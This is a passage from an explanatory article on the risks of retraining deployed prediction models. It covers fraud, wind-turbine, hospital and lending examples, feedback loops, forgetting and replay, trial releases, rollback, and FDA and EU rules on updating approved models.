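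The usual safeguard against faulty data is to check it before every retrain for missing values, impossible values and values that suddenly become constant. These checks need no labels, so Sadeghian and colleagues' system runs them immediately. If it withdraws a new model because the inputs look corrupted, it also blocks retraining until the data recover or a time limit passes. Otherwise the next model could learn the same fault.

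Such checks can also reject real changes. In spring 2020 many shops really sold nothing, so someone has to find out whether a week of zeros is real or a data fault. The checks would also miss the poisoned payments, because each one looks normal. The bank could limit how much any one account contributes to the training data, but it would then learn less from its busiest honest customers.

### Monitors that learn failures as normal

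Some models learn how a healthy machine behaves and raise an alarm when the machine stops behaving that way. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas, 2021) describes one that predicts a turbine's power output from wind speed, turbulence and air temperature.

Suppose a worn part reduces a turbine's output by 0.5% of its original level every month, and the monitor raises an alarm when output is 5% below the model's prediction. With a frozen model, the alarm goes off after ten months. If engineers instead retrain the model every month on the latest three months of data, it predicts the average output of those months. The turbine's output is then never more than about 1% below the prediction, so the alarm never goes off, however worn the part becomes.

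Martinez and colleagues therefore reject continuous adaptation for fault detection in favor of triggered adaptation. They add that operators should not update the model in response to wear, since the monitor is meant to detect it. But a recalibrated sensor or a replaced part can make an update necessary.

Drift detectors are poor at telling these cases apart. Four experts marked periods of drift in three years of data from 98 turbines, and Martinez and colleagues ran ten detectors on the same data. ADWIN found 71% of the marked periods, but only 42% of its alarms matched one. The most precise detector had 57% of its alarms match, but it found only 32% of the periods. The experts judged the charts by eye, so some of the unmatched alarms may have flagged real changes that the experts missed.

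An operator can keep a frozen reference model from a time when the machine was healthy and replace it only after a recorded repair or recalibration. This requires reliable maintenance records and a full year of data for the model to cover every temperature. Checking the models by hand soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 turbines with ten models each have 10,000 models to check.

Retraining can similarly teach a fraud model to treat fraud as normal. Suppose a bank retrains on the last 14 days of payments and labels each one legitimate until someone reports it. If cardholders have reported only half of the frauds so far, the model learns a fraud rate of 6% for payments whose true rate is 12%, and the bank approves them. Waiting until most frauds have been reported avoids this error but leaves the bank with older training data.

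### Correct warnings that look like false alarms

Suppose 200 intensive-care patients a month show a certain pattern of test results, and half of them would die with ordinary care. A model learns this 50% risk and warns doctors whenever a patient's predicted risk exceeds 30%. The doctors treat these patients early, and deaths fall from 100 a month to 40.

The hospital's records now show a 20% death rate for the same pattern. Of the 200 warnings, 160 were for patients who survived, compared with 100 before doctors acted on the warnings. The model's measured error has risen because its warnings helped doctors save patients, and a drift detector may raise an alarm.

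If the hospital retrains on these records, the new model estimates a risk of 20% and stops warning. Doctors go back to ordinary care, and deaths return to 100 a month. The next retraining brings back the 50% estimate and the warnings. This is performative prediction with no stable point, because neither prediction matches the death rate that follows from it.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated this problem using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They set each model's threshold to catch 90% of deaths and measured specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model gave no warning. A model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after it was retrained once.

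An earlier version, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives more detail. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period and applied it to the next. They then changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for a chosen share of the correct warnings and retrained the model. When they changed 5% of these outcomes, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining.

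Such a large drop from so few changed outcomes probably has another cause too. The simulation also assumes that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rates as low-risk die because staff neglect them. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients would die without the model, early treatment saves about 45 patients and about 40 others die of neglect. Those 40 looked low-risk, so a model has to flag many more survivors to catch 90% of all deaths.

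The averages over all retrains fit this explanation. Specificity was 0.60 when warnings had no effect on care, 0.48 when they saved 5% of the correctly flagged patients, and 0.41 when they saved 50%, so a tenfold increase in the share saved lowered specificity by only another 0.07.

Vaid and colleagues also found that using one model can make the data less reliable for another. Of the 1,074 deaths in one training set, 404 were linked to acute kidney injury. A model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury would also prevent some of those deaths, and a death-prediction model built afterwards had 8% to 15% lower specificity. When two models ran at once, acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other's prediction out of date, which reduced each model's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

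Retraining improved predictions in a later study of hospital admissions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* follows a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data through six later years. The model's average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every half-year and 0.892 with retraining every quarter. The study replayed past records, so the model's predictions did not influence the admissions. It shows that retraining can help when a model has not altered its own labels, whereas Vaid and colleagues simulated models that had.

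### Recording the model's influence

Vaid and colleagues tested two remedies. One added an input that records whether staff acted on a prediction for that patient. The other left patients out of the training data if staff had acted on their predictions. For the retrained model, the remedies mostly restored precision across different levels of recall but did not restore specificity.

In the example of the 200 patients, suppose doctors act on half of the warnings, chosen at random. The records then show a death rate of 20% among treated patients and 50% among untreated ones, and a model with treatment as an extra input can learn both rates. The hospital then uses the model's prediction of the risk without treatment to decide whom to warn about. But if doctors treat the sickest patients first, the untreated ones are healthier than average, and the model's estimate of that risk falls below the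 true 50%. If doctors treat everyone, there are no untreated patients to learn from. Dropping treated patients from the training data has the same weaknesses.

Still, a hospital cannot try these corrections without such a record. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to track everyone whose care a model has influenced.

### Refused loans and a group the model does not affect

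A lender doesn't observe whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so it has no labels for them. Suppose 1,000 applicants have missed a payment, and the old model approves only the 100 who have a guarantor. Three of those 100 default. The lender then trains a new model on the approved loans, without the guarantor as an input. The new model predicts a 3% default rate for anyone who has missed a payment, so the lender approves all 1,000. If a quarter of the other 900 default, the lender has 225 bad loans that the old model would have rejected.

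Ordinary tests would not reveal this error. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) tests credit models on loans issued in each year from 2010 to 2018, and one of its policies retrains on loans issued in the previous three years. Refused applicants appear in neither the training data nor the test data. The test is also optimistic about timing, because a lender scoring applicants in 2015 would not yet know the outcome of every 2014 loan.

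The most direct remedy is to keep a group of cases that the model's decisions don't affect. Suppose the bank declines 1,000 payments a month with an estimated fraud rate of 12%. If it approved 100 of them at random, it should expect about 12 frauds, which would cost $4,800 at $400 each. If the true rate has fallen to 4%, as in the earlier pandemic example, it would see about four frauds and could stop turning away honest customers. When the bank retrains, each of the 100 payments should count ten times, because it stands for ten declined ones.

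This safeguard can lead to deaths in a hospital. If the hospital withheld the warning for a random tenth of the 200 patients, 20 would receive ordinary care and about six more patients would die each month. Withholding warnings is easier to justify when nobody knows whether acting on them helps.

### Forgetting rarer and older cases

Training only on recent data removes outdated examples, but also valid examples of cases that have become rare. Suppose a factory used to make product A and now mostly makes product B. Machines making A tend to fail when vibration passes 8 on some scale, and machines making B when it passes 5. If engineers continue training a model on B's data alone, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two products, its alarm level moves towards 5. It then raises false alarms on healthy machines that still make A.

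Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied how models forget what they learned from older data when they are trained on new data. The study used five years of maintenance data from the German manufacturer Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The factory kept introducing new configurations while the older ones stayed in production. Continual-learning methods, which aim to prevent this forgetting, reduced cost-related measures by more than 40%. They also predicted failures better than alternatives such as continuing to train the model on new data or keeping a separate model for each configuration.

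The result applies to companies that, like Bosch, produce too much sensor data to store it all and retrain on it repeatedly. A company with less data could compare these methods with a full retrain, which may do just as well.

A common way to prevent forgetting is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training data. Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) built a replay system for industrial sensors. The amount of old data affects how well replay works. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers continued training an image classifier through ten stages. The final model was about as good as one trained from scratch when they included all the earlier data, but about 17 points worse when they included none.

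Replaying a small share of the earlier training data during retraining is sometimes enough to prevent most of the loss in performance. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tests a language model that had trained on repeated solutions to reasoning problems. Gentle further training made it lose 13.1 points more than a comparison model, but the extra loss was only 1.1 points when 6.25% of each batch consisted of its earlier training texts. In one stress test with harsher further training, the model kept only 55.8% of its performance with replay, compared with 22.5% without it.

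Forgetting also affects systems that change in ways other than retraining on a fixed dataset. *ESCROW* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises AI agents for company workflows after they fail. Over four rounds of revision, success on older cases fell from 0.857 to 0.70. When the system kept the solved cases and checked each revision against them, success stayed near 0.84.

Replay costs storage and computing, and it is the wrong remedy after real concept drift, when the old examples mislead the model.

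### Testing a new model on live cases

Retraining can help one type of model and harm another on the same data. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) compares heating demand forecasts from frozen models with those from models retrained after KSWIN drift alarms between 2021 and 2024. Retraining reduced the average error across eight model types every year. One model's error fell from 30.0% to 19.3% of average demand, but two simple neural networks got worse.

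An operator can catch such failures safely by running the new model in the background, where nobody acts on its predictions. However, the operator has to wait for labels, which can take months in medicine, and the results can be misleading when the deployed model changes outcomes.

In the hospital example, the deployed model warns about all 200 patients, doctors act, and 160 survive, so the model appears to make 160 errors. A new model running in the background never warns about them and appears to make only 40 errors, one for each patient who died. The hospital would choose the new model, and 60 more patients a month would die.

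To avoid this, the hospital can randomly assign patients to the old or new model, let doctors act on the warnings, and compare deaths instead of prediction errors. Of every 100 patients with the pattern, about 20 would die under the old model and 50 under the new one.

Smaller differences take many cases to detect. Suppose the old fraud model catches 70% of frauds and the new one catches 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs about 360 frauds per model. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, that means about 180,000 payments per model. The bank must also wait for the labels, and the worse model handles half of the payments in the meantime.

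*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that a randomised trial of a clinical model usually takes a year or more, by which time the model may be out of date. The definition of the outcome can also change during a trial, as it would have in a sepsis trial running in 2016, when international guidelines redefined sepsis.

Smaller trials reduce the drawbacks of a trial release but don't eliminate them. In Sadeghian and colleagues' tests, removing the trial release, and with it the option to roll back, raised the score on 11 of 13 streams when the penalty for a retrain was as low as one error.

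### What rollback can and cannot undo

If a new model fails, the operator can restore the old one if it still exists. At Meta, Askari and colleagues save each night's model as a fixed version and change a pointer to put the newest one into service. Engineers could restore an earlier model by moving the pointer back, but the company keeps old versions for only a limited time. If a slow fault takes months to notice, every good version could already be deleted.

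Rollback also restores the old model's weaknesses, and if the relationship between inputs and outcomes really has changed, the old model is out of date too. Rollback does not repair the records either. The shop's sales history still shows 75 tubs a day, and the hospital's records still show that patients with a dangerous pattern usually survive. Anyone who later trains a model on these records needs to know which model was in service when they were made.

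### Rules on updating approved models

Regulated operators may also need permission to change a model. In the United States, a manufacturer that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a plan for future changes in advance.

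Under the FDA's guidance on such plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer should describe the intended changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release a retrained model without a new application if the model meets the protocol. This does not apply to changes outside the plan, such as a new medical purpose.

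The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar provision for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. Changes that the provider defined at the original assessment do not require a new assessment. Separate EU banking rules require banks that calculate their capital with their own credit-risk models to get a supervisor's permission before materially changing one.

When rules require an operator to get permission before changing a deployed model, nightly retraining is practical only if the operator can test every new model automatically against criteria fixed in advance. Such rules also favour leaving a model alone, because the operator can keep using it without permission while its accuracy falls, although duties such as reporting serious incidents still apply.

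American credit rules, however, give lenders some reason to update their models. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only in a statistically sound scoring system. For the system to qualify, the lender must periodically revalidate it and adjust it when necessary to keep it predictive.
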